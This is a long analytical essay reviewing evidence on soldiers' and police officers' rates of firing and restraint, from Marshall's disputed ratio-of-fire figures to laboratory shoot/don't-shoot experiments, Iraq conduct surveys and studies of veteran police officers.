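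The evidence from Makin is more damaging to Marshall's claim, because he did conduct the long group interviews there. The army's published account of the battle, which two colleagues edited from his manuscript, criticizes "trigger-happy" men. One morning an engineer ran along the lagoon shore shouting that 150 Japanese were in the trees. Men nearby began firing into bushes and treetops. The engineer then admitted that he had seen no enemy and had only heard shooting, but officers could not get the men to stop. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, adds that Marshall recalled the wild shooting in his memoirs. He had chosen not to report it at the time because he already believed that too little firing was the serious problem.

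An interviewer who asked those men the next day whether they had fired would have recorded a high firing rate, even though every shot at the trees was a false alarm.

One of Marshall's defenders is his former personal assistant in Europe (evidently Westover), who replied to Smoler's article in American Heritage's *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He concedes that the 400 or 600 interviews were an obvious exaggeration, that the true number for the war was perhaps a hundred, and that Marshall put a figure on something he could not count. But he says Marshall was right not to ask soldiers whether they had fired, since they would have answered about as truthfully as schoolchildren asked whether they had brushed their teeth. He insists that he and Marshall did discuss how many men fired. He also agreed with Marshall that a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive, having seen this himself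 with green divisions in Africa and Italy.

Marshall's grandson, a newspaper columnist, said that reports by other combat historians in an archive at El Paso supported the theory. According to the History News Network, the editor of American Heritage stood by Smoler's article but admitted, "We don't know what the truth is." Engen, a critic of the theory, found a few wartime complaints that infantrymen did not fire, nearly all in American reports.

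So it would be rash to say that every American rifleman fired. The generals who told Leinbaugh they had never noticed a problem are not very good witnesses either, since generals see few riflemen in action. But the defence does not support the number. "A large share were not aggressive" may well be true, but it gives no figure to subtract from 55%.

### Soldiers who held fire on purpose

Engen, a Canadian military historian, points out that even if Marshall counted correctly and four men in five did not fire in a given fight, this would not show a reluctance to kill. Marshall met most companies only once, so he could not know whether the same men failed to fire in every battle or a different fifth did the shooting each time. If the same men always did the shooting, the army relied on a few fighters, but if the shooters changed, they were ordinary soldiers who sometimes had a target and usually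 did not.

Engen lists fear and exhaustion as possible reasons for not firing, but also having no target and being ordered not to shoot. He emphasizes fire discipline, which means deliberately holding fire until it will be effective. The Canadian army, which fought the same enemy as the Americans in the same theatres, trained its soldiers to do this. In March 1943 a Canadian corps commander passed on the view of officers back from North Africa that troops always opened fire too soon, which gave away their position and wasted ammunition they would need later. A training memorandum of May 1944 told soldiers to wait, and wait again, "even if you are frantically excited".

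Canadian infantry officers also filled in several hundred questionnaires soon after leaving combat in 1944 and 1945, and they were candid about what had gone wrong. A few mentioned exhausted or newly arrived men who took little part in the fighting, but officers who criticised the volume of rifle fire complained that there was too much of it. British and Canadian weapons teams interviewed officers and private soldiers from more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, and do not seem to have noticed large numbers of men who would not shoot. Engen grants that silence is not proof, but the teams' job was to find out how infantrymen used their weapons, and a problem affecting three-quarters of them would have been hard to miss.

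American surveys from the war also suggest that inexperienced men fired too readily. When Samuel Stouffer's research team asked soldiers which mistakes replacements made, shooting before they could see a target was a more common answer than freezing. Experienced men made all the mistakes less often. Engen suggests that a falling rate of fire could therefore be a sign of good training, the reverse of what Marshall assumed. If novices fire out of nerves and experienced soldiers wait, a trainer who measures success by the ratio of fire may be rewarding soldiers for panicking.

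### Korea

For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, who witnessed Marshall's group interviews in Korea. As a young lieutenant, Brennan escorted Marshall to the front at least two or three times in the spring of 1953, around the time of the battle of Pork Chop Hill. Half a dozen tired enlisted men would sit in a sandbag bunker for an hour or two while Marshall asked what they had seen, where they had been and what others did. Brennan thought this worked very well for reconstructing a fight. Marshall jotted a few cryptic notes on a stenographer's pad. He sometimes asked directly about firing, but not of every man, and the subject mostly came up in passing.

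Brennan had read *Men Against Fire* in training, and he asked Marshall whether the percentages would stand up to scrutiny. Nearly fifty years later, he was no longer sure he had got a definite answer. He recalled that his own men on patrol had fired fairly consistently once told to, and had come back needing ammunition.

Chambers concludes that the figure of one quarter for the Second World War was "probably a guess", and he doubts that Marshall's lost notebooks contain the data. Brennan watched Marshall's interviews on a later trip than the one that produced the 55% figure, so his memory is better evidence about Marshall's habits than about that figure. But on the earlier trip Marshall reached the troops two or three weeks after the fighting, so the interviews behind the 55% were probably less reliable than the ones Brennan watched.

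Kelly Jordan accepts Marshall's Korean figures but disputes the cause in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2002), which Chambers summarises. He argues that firing rose because squads had become smaller and carried more automatic weapons, and that training had little to do with it.

A change in squad size and weapons could double the firing ratio without making any rifleman readier to shoot. Marshall believed that men on machine guns and similar weapons fired reliably, while ordinary riflemen did not. As an invented example, if two men in a squad of twelve have automatic weapons and always fire, and each of the ten riflemen fires in one fight out of ten, an average of three men fire, or 25%. If the squad shrinks to nine and four men have automatic weapons, an average of 4.5 men fire, or 50%, even though each rifleman still fires in one fight out of ten.

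The fighting had also changed. Marshall's Korean report included men defending a perimeter at night, most of whom he said fired. McFann and colleagues noted that the Second World War had little defensive fighting after its first year, and that the rifle is suited to defence. In Korea the enemy attacked at midnight and at very short range, which gave a defending soldier a target and a strong reason to shoot, whatever targets he had trained on.

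Jordan's explanation relies on the same doubtful 55% figure as the one it replaces. But it shows that even a reader who trusts Marshall can explain the firing rate in Korea without conditioning, and the TRAINFIRE dates support the same conclusion.

### Vietnam

Marshall also went to Vietnam and concluded that it was not unusual for close to 100% of American infantrymen to fire in a firefight. Grossman's figure of 90 to 95% is similar. By then Marshall was something of a legend in the army, and his earlier figures had made officers worry that their men would not shoot.

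By far the best evidence comes from Russell Glenn, who surveyed 258 veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division in 1987 and summarised the results in a magazine article on HistoryNet. Only nine said they had never fired on the enemy. Because veterans might not admit to never firing, Glenn also asked about their comrades. They estimated that in a given engagement about 84% of the men with rifles and other individual weapons fired, as did about 90% of those on machine guns and other crew weapons.

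The first result, nine out of 258 or 3.5%, is weaker than it looks because a low firing rate in each fight could also produce it. Suppose each man in Vietnam had only a 20% chance of firing in any one fight, as Marshall would have feared, and chance alone determined who fired. After 15 fights, the share who had never fired would be $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%. The single-engagement estimate of 84% is the one to compare with Marshall's, and it is far above anything he reported for the Second World War.

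Glenn's survey is limited because it relied on veterans of one division, who were recalling events from about two decades earlier and judging men they often could not see or hear during a fight. But its figure can be traced to a source, unlike the others in the series. Glenn contrasted his results with Marshall's figures, but he also noted that a survey about Vietnam could not show how willing Americans had been to fire in the Second World War. Nobody put the same questions to veterans of 1944, so the survey shows a high rate of firing but cannot show that the rate had risen.

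He also asked why the remaining men did not fire. The most common reason was fear. Of those who offered an explanation, 80% named it among the causes, though the fear usually passed. Some men, such as medics and radio operators, had other jobs that they would have had to stop doing to fire a rifle. Harold Moore, a battalion commander, wrote that he was tempted to join the shooting at Landing Zone X-Ray in 1965 but decided that his duty was to lead. New arrivals were often confused, and rifles jammed.

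Other veterans described restraint in the strict sense. A soldier at the back of a column in thick jungle could hear a fight ahead but would have hit his own side if he had fired. Ambush parties let a much larger force walk past. Patrols sent to gather information stayed quiet to avoid discovery, and some units were in areas where firing was forbidden. All of these men lowered the ratio of fire, so an officer trying to raise it from 84% to 100% would have had to train some of them to fire when they shouldn't.

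### What conditioning can take credit for

The claim that conditioning raised firing rates has a reasonable mechanism but very little evidence. Many of the men who went to Vietnam had learned to shoot after the army adopted TRAINFIRE, and by the veterans' account most of them fired, as Grossman would predict. But they also carried rifles capable of automatic fire, often met the enemy at close quarters in ambushes, and were trained by an army that had worried about Marshall's numbers for years. Nobody compared men from the old and new courses in battle, and in the one controlled comparison on a range, the new course did not make recruits shoot more.

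The size of training's effect on firing rates cannot be determined, because there is no reliable figure for 1944. A rise from 15% of riflemen firing in 1944 to 84% in Vietnam would be enormous, but if the true figure for 1944 was 70%, better weapons might explain the difference. The evidence does not establish even a modest effect of training, though it would be odd if rehearsing an action had no influence on frightened men.

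The belief that few soldiers fire also affected how soldiers acted. American Heritage repeats Spiller's story of a new American lieutenant who went out with a South Vietnamese patrol in 1971 and walked into an ambush. The experienced soldiers took cover and tried to work out where the enemy was, but the lieutenant jumped up and began emptying his magazine until an American captain tackled him. The lieutenant explained that he had learned in training that only a quarter of troops fire, and that the important thing was to set an example by shooting back at once.

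The soldier had learned from his instructors to be fast and willing to fire. Neither Marshall nor Glenn collected data on how often soldiers like him fired at someone who was not the enemy, or on whether soldiers who had trained differently did so less often.

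## Laboratory experiments on decisions to shoot

In the laboratory, psychologists can count shots fired at people who pose no threat, which Marshall and Glenn left out. The experimenter knows exactly who appeared, how often and for how long, whereas nobody has that information after a battle.

### When nearly every figure is an enemy

In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task*, Wilson, Head and Helton (2013) gave laser guns to 13 adults with little experience of firearms and stationed them one at a time in a hallway. Every four seconds, a research assistant in a black balaclava stepped into a doorway about six metres away, aimed a similar gun at the volunteer, and stepped back after a second and a half. A backwards cap marked an enemy and a forwards cap marked a friend. Each volunteer saw 180 appearances in which 89% were enemies and 180 in which 11% were.

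The volunteers shot 33% of the friends when most of the figures were enemies, but only 1% when most were friends, so the caps can't have been very hard to read. They fired 137 milliseconds sooner on average when enemies were common, and those who fired fastest tended to shoot more friends. These results fit both the race between firing and stopping and a looser criterion for firing. The miss rate can't distinguish between these explanations, because volunteers missed only about 1% of the enemies under either mixture and had hardly any room to improve.

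The same laboratory then ran a more realistic experiment. In *Friendly Fire and the Proportion of Friends to Foes* (2014), by Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, students searched the rooms and corridors of one floor of a building, where nine people were waiting with laser guns. Enemies wore hats. The students fired more wrongful shots when 89% of the people were enemies, but there was little difference between 11% and 50%. The analysis covers only seven students, who each met 36 people per condition. At 89%, each student had about four chances to shoot a friend, or 28 for the whole group, so a few shots either way would have changed the result.

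A larger experiment using a keyboard gave a similar result. For *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (2016), Wilson and colleagues showed students pictures of two military robots and told them to press a key for one and do nothing for the other. The robot that called for a key press appeared in 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of the trials. As that share rose, the 28 students in the analysis responded faster and wrongly pressed the key more often. At 95%, they held back in only about 30% of the trials where they should have. The researchers suspect that errors climb steeply above a threshold between 65% and 80%. They may be right, but they tested only four proportions, and a straight line also fitted the results fairly well.

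The ratio of hostile to non-hostile figures also seems to matter in simulations that trainers use. *Developing scenarios that evoke shoot/don't-shoot errors* (2021) covers several shooting scenarios built for military training, and this ratio was one of the factors that predicted whether the shooter would hit someone by mistake.

The 2016 experiment gives a reason to doubt that repeated firing had worn away the volunteers' restraint. Wilson and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people switch between responding to anything that appears and checking what it is first. If 95% of the pictures call for a response, responding at once is right 95% of the time. Each fast success makes people more likely to respond at once again, and each mistake makes them more likely to check. The students had also been told the share of "go" pictures before each round, and they reported thinking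 more about the task as that share rose, which would be surprising if they were responding mindlessly.

If this account is right, the volunteers were adapting to the odds. Within half an hour, the same person was careful when the odds were 50% and careless when they were 95%, regardless of the order of the rounds. That supports the view that incentives determine restraint, at least over short periods.

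These experiments can't show whether a habit of shooting formed under one set of odds persists when the odds change, because the researchers varied the order of the rounds so that any effect of one round on the next would average out. That effect is the most important one for an army, because its recruits eventually leave the range.

### Fear, and a gun that is already aimed

In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 police officers with videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered unarmed. The officers took the test both with a cannon beside the screen that could fire small plastic bullets at them and with the cannon switched off.

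When the cannon was on, the officers shot surrendering suspects more often. They also shot at armed suspects sooner and less accurately. They looked in the same places as before, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers were acting on what they expected to see. In signal detection terms, their criterion for shooting had loosened.

Anxiety may not be the whole explanation. A plastic bullet hurts, which makes failing to shoot an attacker worse and so lowers the best criterion for shooting. A calm officer who disliked pain might have done the same. Real gunfights also combine fear with a risk of injury. Although the distinction matters little to the person surrendering, it matters for training, because teaching officers to stay calm would help only with the part of the shift that fear causes.

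Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, conclude from earlier research that practice alone does not improve decisions when anxiety is high. Milder threats have less consistent effects. In a master's thesis, *Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors* (2019), Rovers had students face two opponents on a screen. A mistake against one brought a 97-decibel burst of noise, and a mistake against the other brought a quiet sound. Before training, the students were no slower to stop themselves when facing the loud opponent.

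Officers can also change how long it takes them to fire. In September 2016 a policeman in El Cajon, California, pointed his pistol at Alfred Olango while ordering him to take his hand out of his pocket. Olango pulled out a vaping device, held it in both hands and thrust it towards the officer, who shot him dead. Taylor (2021), an article on "engineering resilience" into decisions to shoot, opens with this case. It notes that the Los Angeles police classed 30 of their 211 shootings between 2013 and 2017 as based on a mistaken perception of this kind.

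Taylor randomly assigned 313 serving officers to different muzzle positions in a firearms simulator. When the officers could not see a person's hands, a lower muzzle led to significantly fewer wrongful shots and did not significantly slow their response to real attackers. This is probably because an officer who is already aiming only has to move a finger to fire, while one who has to raise the gun gets a little longer to see what is in the person's hand. The lower muzzle delays the shot without changing the officer's ability to stop.

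Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment by Head and Helton that supports the same conclusion. Volunteers had to move a mouse pointer to a picture before they could click on it. The extra movement slowed them down, and they made fewer mistaken clicks.

Delay also puts officers at risk. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* (2022), a study of police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it and fire. Officers who were already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to shoot back. An officer with a lowered gun would presumably take even longer. Taylor's result therefore supports accepting the extra delay of a lowered gun while a suspect's hands are hidden, but not once a weapon is visible.

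### Police officers compared with civilians

If training to shoot made people worse at holding fire, police officers should shoot more unarmed people than civilians do. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared the two groups on a video game. Photographs of Black and white men appeared without warning in parks, car parks and similar scenes. Half the men held guns, and the other half held something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone. Players had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot".

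The players were 124 officers from Denver, 113 officers from 14 states attending a training seminar, and 127 civilians recruited at Denver's motor vehicle offices. Because everyone made few mistakes, the researchers repeated the game with 31 more Denver officers and 45 civilians and cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds.

| Players | Time allowed | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion ($c$), white men | Criterion ($c$), Black men |
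|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers from 14 states | 850 ms | 3.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Denver officers | 850 ms | 3.5 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Denver civilians | 850 ms | 3.2 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Denver officers | 630 ms | 2.3 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Denver civilians | 630 ms | 1.4 | −0.19 | −0.30 |

The officers were better than the civilians at telling guns from other objects, and less ready to shoot. In the slower game, they were also 9 to 16 milliseconds faster. Under the signal detection formulas, the average values from the quick game correspond to an officer who shoots 89% of armed men and 15% of unarmed men, and a civilian who shoots 83% of armed men and 32% of unarmed men.

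The difference in sensitivity may explain part of the difference in criterion. Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 40 for not shooting him. They gained 5 for not shooting an unarmed man and lost 20 for shooting him. A miss therefore left a player 50 points worse off than the correct choice, and a false alarm 25. This scoring favoured shooting in doubtful cases, and players who were worse at telling guns from phones had more of those. For the quick game, the formula puts the best criterion at about −0.3 for the officers and −0.5 for the civilians. Both groups were less ready to shoot than that, by about the same amount. So although the civilians were "trigger-happy" compared with the officers, they may have been about as willing to give up points to avoid shooting someone unarmed.

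That cannot explain why the civilians set a lower criterion for Black men than for white men, since they were about equally good at spotting guns in both cases. The officers' criterion did not clearly differ by race. In the slower game, however, all three groups had the same bias in their reaction times. They were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and slower to decide against shooting unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Correll and colleagues think the stereotype still came to mind for the officers, who kept it from determining their decisions. This is plausible, although the evidence that the officers' criterion was less biased than the civilians' is weaker than the evidence that officers were better at spotting guns. The difference in criterion bias between the three groups could easily have been due to chance in the slower game, and it just missed the usual threshold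 for significance in the quick one.

The comparison counts against the idea that firearms training in general makes people shoot the unarmed, but it does not prove that training caused the officers' better results. People who choose police work and pass selection may differ from drivers renewing a licence, and so may officers who volunteer to have their shooting decisions studied. The researchers also paid officers $50 and civilians $20. Correll and colleagues say that silhouettes at the firing range could appear armed or unarmed, so these officers had practised holding fire as well as shooting.

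Differences among the officers are a little more informative. Officers from the 14 states reported how much training of each kind they had received. Those who had done more simulated building searches, in which actors may attack with painful but harmless ammunition, were better at telling armed from unarmed men ($r = 0.20$) and perhaps slower to resort to shooting. Time on firing ranges, in classrooms or with video simulators did not predict better or worse performance. The correlation for building searches accounts for about 4% of the variation, and it may be due to chance because the researchers tested several kinds of training. But if time on the range strongly eroded restraint, officers with more of it should have made more false alarms.

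### What practice changes, and how long it lasts

Correll and colleagues tested the effect of practice on 58 students, who played two rounds of 80 trials and two more rounds 48 hours later. In the second round of each day, the students were better at telling guns from other objects and no longer set a lower criterion for shooting Black men. Both improvements had disappeared by the start of the second session.

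The students kept their gain in speed, responding faster on the second day than on the first, with no significant change in their overall readiness to shoot or their sensitivity. Quicker responses therefore did not measurably increase false alarms, in a game where half the figures were unarmed and shooting them lost points. This is some evidence against the idea that speed alone erodes restraint. However, the part of the skill that protects unarmed people faded first, which is a warning to trainers. The students had also practised for less than an hour in total, whereas Denver recruits spent 72 hours on weapons training.

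Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020), in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, asked whether the benefits of practice depend on having attention to spare. Some students practised the game for 116 trials and others for 16. All then played while a voice read out numbers. In one round they could ignore the numbers, in another they had to say whether each number was above or below five, and in the hardest they had to say whether it was higher or lower than the one before. The analysis covers 122 students.

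When they could ignore the voice, the practised students used almost the same criterion for Black men (−0.03) and white men (−0.02), while the novices were far readier to shoot Black men (−0.25 against 0.09). In the hardest round, the practised students' criteria were −0.06 for Black men and 0.17 for white men, and they were as biased as the novices. So they had learned to correct their bias through deliberate effort, which they could not manage while doing something else. The researchers point out that real police encounters are tiring and frightening, so the officers who most need the benefit of practice may be least able to use it.

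Fear and distraction seem to affect decisions to shoot differently. Officers frightened by the plastic bullets became readier to shoot, while students distracted by the numbers task became worse at telling guns from phones but no readier to shoot overall. Other results on mental load are mixed. Edgar (2020), in *Real life does not always get in the way*, describes an experiment by Munnik and colleagues in which a memory task did not increase friendly fire but made people worse at hitting the targets they were supposed to shoot. When Head and Helton added the same memory task to one in which volunteers had to respond to nearly everything, wrongful responses increased. Mental load may weaken restraint most when firing has become the routine response, but two experiments are limited evidence for this.

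### Training people to stop

People could practise stopping itself instead of shooting decisions. The usual exercise is the stop-signal task, in which a player presses a key when a picture appears but must cancel the press if a second signal follows, as it does on some trials. The computer adjusts the delay before this signal until the player manages to stop about half the time, which lets it estimate how long stopping takes.

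Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), in *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, tested whether such exercises reduce wrongful shots. They began with 88 volunteers, who played a Nintendo Wii shooting game with a pistol-shaped remote control. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, each room in the game held three to nine armed enemies and one to five civilians. Players lost points for shooting a civilian, and the scenario ended if they hit five.

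Volunteers who were slower to stop on the stop-signal task shot more civilians, but general motor impulsiveness did not predict civilian casualties. The researchers then randomly assigned 57 of the volunteers to practise either stopping or searching for objects on a screen, in three one-hour sessions on consecutive days. Afterwards, the group that practised stopping shot fewer civilians than before, while the search group did not improve. The volunteers who reported the most symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder improved the most.

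Random assignment makes this the best laboratory evidence that people can train restraint separately from shooting, but it is unclear what the volunteers learned. After three hours of practising not pressing a key, they may simply have guessed that they were meant to hold back and become more cautious. Rovers notes that Biggs and colleagues did not measure stopping speed before and after training, so they could not check whether faster stopping caused the improvement. They also mixed stop-signal exercises with go/no-go exercises, in which the player presses a key for some pictures and ignores others.

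Rovers tried to resolve this with 44 students. For 22 minutes a day over six days, 31 did stop-signal exercises at home and 13 did go/no-go exercises. Afterwards, both groups stopped faster and made fewer shooting errors, but neither improved more than the other. Both kinds of exercise may work, but Rovers had no group that skipped the exercises, so it's at least as likely that the students had got used to the shooting test.

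A stricter trial found no benefit for shooting decisions. For *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?* (2023), Harris, Wilson and colleagues published their analysis plan before collecting data and randomly assigned 73 students to one of two versions of an online task. Both groups looked for a person with a weapon among five pictures, but for one group a brightly coloured distractor sometimes appeared. After about six half-hour sessions, the group that had practised ignoring the distractor did better on a standard test of resisting distraction, but no better on a task that required responding to armed people and ignoring unarmed ones.

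Ignoring a coloured picture is different from cancelling a movement, so this is not quite a failed replication of the 2015 experiment. A third of the students also dropped out before the second round of tests. But the result fits a wider pattern Harris and colleagues describe, in which people who practise a mental exercise get better at similar exercises and seldom at anything else.

The one study with real weapons, *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* (2019), is more encouraging. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues tested trained police officers, who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons before and after cognitive training, and report significant improvements. This counters the objection that only students with toy guns benefit, but the targets could not shoot back, so the officers did not have to hold their fire while afraid.

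Stopping ability seems to matter beyond computer exercises. Biggs and Pettijohn (2022), in *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, gave people a battery of tests, then ran them through existing military training scenarios with realistic weapons. Stopping ability was the better predictor of whether someone would hit a person they should have spared, while response speed was the better predictor of how many rounds they fired. Both results held after the researchers accounted for marksmanship.

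Biggs and Pettijohn's results suggest that the ability to fire quickly and the ability to hold fire vary somewhat independently between people, so a course could in principle improve both. However, their study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they became faster with practice.

### What a button press assumes

Many of these tests give people few chances to shoot wrongly, or make wrongful shots too unlikely to reveal changes in restraint. *Examining cognition in action* (2025) includes a drill with 25 armed figures and only five unarmed ones, so a single wrongful shot changes a person's score by 20 percentage points. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) tested 52 police cadets, none of whom fired wrongly at any point. The training made cadets faster, but the scenarios could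 not have detected an improvement in restraint and would have missed a small loss.

Biggs, who has probably done as much as anyone to connect shooting errors with the ability to stop, warns in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions* (2022) that putting these decisions into a go/no-go task builds in several assumptions about the use of force. Some appear in the experiments above. The player has to decide at once and can only fire or do nothing, while a real officer can often step behind a car, shout a warning or wait. The games also count it as correct to shoot anyone with a weapon, so a player can get a perfect score by shooting everyone with a gun and no one with a phone, without judging whether an armed person is a threat.

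*A Reasonable Officer* describes a scenario that tests for this. Police officers faced a person who was holding a knife and threatening only self-harm. After the officers had shot this person, a bystander suddenly pointed a phone at them and said it was recording. Of 122 participants, 25 shot the bystander, which is the kind of error that Correll's game measures. Fourteen made a different error by shooting the person with the knife while the threat was still only self-harm, and five of them also shot the bystander.

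The odds that an officer shot the person with the knife too early were 37% higher for each step up in level of training and 12% higher for each additional year of service. These correlations are based on 14 errors, and the most highly trained officers may also have faced the most violence at work. But this is the only result here that suggests that training may erode restraint. The officers could see the knife clearly, and neither better eyesight nor faster stopping would have prevented the mistake.

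## Surveys, records and inquiries on restraint in the field

Outside the laboratory, the effects of training are even harder to separate from those of exposure to violence. Armies give the most combat training to the people they send to fight, and many of those people asked for combat roles. If they are later more violent than others, the cause could be the training, the fighting or the kind of person who seeks such roles. No survey or set of records fully separates these three explanations, but a few comparisons rule one out.

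### What troops in Iraq reported

In 2006 the American commander in Iraq asked the army's Mental Health Advisory Team, which surveyed troops there every year, to add questions about ethics. The team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines for its fourth report, MHAT IV. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) reported that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Human Rights First published figures showing that 17% of each group would have treated all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life.

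Fewer people reported acting on these opinions. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) says about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, meaning they had needlessly damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked someone. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat or who screened positive for a mental health problem.

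The 10% figure is less reliable than it looks. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) lists the soldiers' answers separately, and the share who reported damaging property is by itself 13%.

| Soldiers reporting this at least once (Warner and colleagues) | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
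| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Unit members "modify" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Unit members "ignore" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |

Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that anger was normal in people who had seen friends killed. She said the troops were not acting on it, and credited leadership and training. But some troops said they had acted on it. The team also had not compared troops with different training, so the survey could neither support nor refute her explanation.

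The next year's report, the U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), is more useful because it reports how misconduct varied with time in Iraq. Among 2,195 soldiers, reports of insulting civilians, damaging property and hitting people were more common among those who had been there longer, up to about the ninth or tenth month, and less common after that. The soldiers did their rifle-range training before they arrived, so it can't easily explain a rise during the tour. The number of combat experiences a soldier reported accounted for the whole rise, but not for the later fall.

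Nine experiences could each account on their own for the link between time in Iraq and insulting civilians. They included shooting at the enemy, handling human remains, and seeing dead or badly injured Americans. Soldiers train to shoot, but the other two are things that happen to them. Grief and anger would explain why all nine experiences are on the list, while the idea that practice in acting erodes restraint would explain only one or two.

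Soldiers on their second, third or fourth deployment were no more likely to report misconduct than those on their first, although they had more mental health problems. This counts somewhat against the idea that restraint erodes steadily with repeated deployment. But the worst offenders may have left the army before they could deploy again, and the survey covered different soldiers at different stages of their tours rather than following the same soldiers over time. Local medical staff and commanders chose who took part, and nobody had validated the questions about ethics.

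It's unclear how much mental illness contributes to misconduct beyond the effect of combat itself. In the 2007 data, adjusted for time spent outside the base, 48% of junior soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem had insulted non-combatants, compared with 27% of the others. Warner and colleagues found that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) no longer predicted misconduct in one brigade once they accounted for combat. The frequency and intensity of combat predicted it best.

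These surveys have a more basic limit as evidence about conditioning, because none of the five questions about conduct covered shooting a non-combatant. A soldier who kicks a civilian has not mistaken him for an enemy or fired too quickly, and no instructor drilled him in kicking. The questions about rules of engagement, a force's orders on when its members may shoot, come closest to measuring the restraint that rifle training might damage.

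### Officers who spent longer learning restraint

Andrew Bell, a researcher at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compared people whose training did differ. Bell (2024), *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, summarises his survey of 1,126 American officer trainees at the start or the end of their courses. (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of war.) Some were on the four-year course at the West Point military academy, some trained part-time at civilian universities, and others took a three-month course. All three programmes teach the same rules, but West Point spends far more hours on them.

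Trainees also answered a question about whether they would risk the safety of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. New trainees in every programme were ambivalent or put their unit first. Those finishing the two shorter programmes answered about the same way, whereas those finishing West Point put civilians ahead of their own troops. Civilian students showed no such change between the beginning and end of university, so getting older does not explain it. The shorter programmes did affect answers when the choice was between civilians and a military objective, which suggests that restraint is harder to teach when it puts comrades at risk.

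West Point cadets also spend four years learning to be soldiers, so if military training in general eroded concern for civilians, they should have shown it more than people who trained for three months. But this inference is about their whole education, and Bell did not measure how much anyone had practised shooting. He also compared new trainees with different people who were about to finish, so some of the shift could come from who dropped out.

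Trainees also bring their own values to training. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 university training battalions and found that those who leaned Democratic generally gave more priority to protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican. Part of the gap remained after sustained training, so the same course would produce different survey answers in an army that recruited differently.

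Bell then asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led them. West Point graduates enforced the law of war more than other officers did but were no stricter about rules in general, so a stricter temperament is a less likely explanation. They also seemed to stress ethics and civilian protection more, but these differences were not statistically significant.

Veterans whose leaders said that protecting civilians was part of "who we are as American soldiers" reported that their units put much more weight on doing so, even after Bell accounted for enemy threat, time under fire and unit discipline. This is the strongest relationship in his data but probably the least trustworthy, because the same veteran rated both the leader and the unit. Anyone who remembered a deployment fondly could have rated both highly. The data also include no counts of civilian deaths or accounts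 from local residents.

### Police officers who had been soldiers

Grossman's safeguard is that soldiers learn to fire only under authority. If this safeguard works, their conditioning should do little harm after they leave the army. Police work is a hard test of this because former soldiers who join the police carry guns again, under stricter rules and among civilians.

*Does military veteran status and deployment history impact officer involved shootings* (2019), a case-control study by Reingle Gonzalez and colleagues, used ten years of Dallas police records to match officers who had been in a shooting with officers of the same sex who never had. The researchers then checked the military records of all 516 officers. According to The Marshall Project's *Police With Military Experience More Likely to Shoot* (2018), close to a third of the officers who had been in a shooting were veterans,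 compared with 16% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of having been in a shooting were 1.94 times as high for veterans who had never deployed as for officers who had never served, and 2.9 times as high for veterans who had deployed.

The lower number is more interesting here because it comes from veterans who never deployed. They had army training but did not fight in a war, so combat can't explain their result. The higher number is also weak evidence about combat, because only 10% of the deployed veterans had gone to Iraq or Afghanistan after September 2001, and the researchers could not tell who had been in a combat zone.

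That leaves training and selection, and the records can't separate them. People who join the army and then the police may be more willing than other officers to take dangerous assignments, or supervisors may prefer to give them those assignments. Cartwright and Morgan (2021), in *With a broad brush*, accept the results within their limits but object that the analysis left out confounding variables and that its conclusion treats veterans as if they were all alike.

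The outcome is also a poor measure of restraint. It counts all police shootings, whether the person shot was firing at the officer or holding a phone, so it combines hits with false alarms. A careful officer in a violent district can also be in more shootings than a careless one with a desk job. To test for spill-over, researchers would need to know how many threatening encounters each officer had and how many of the shootings were mistakes.

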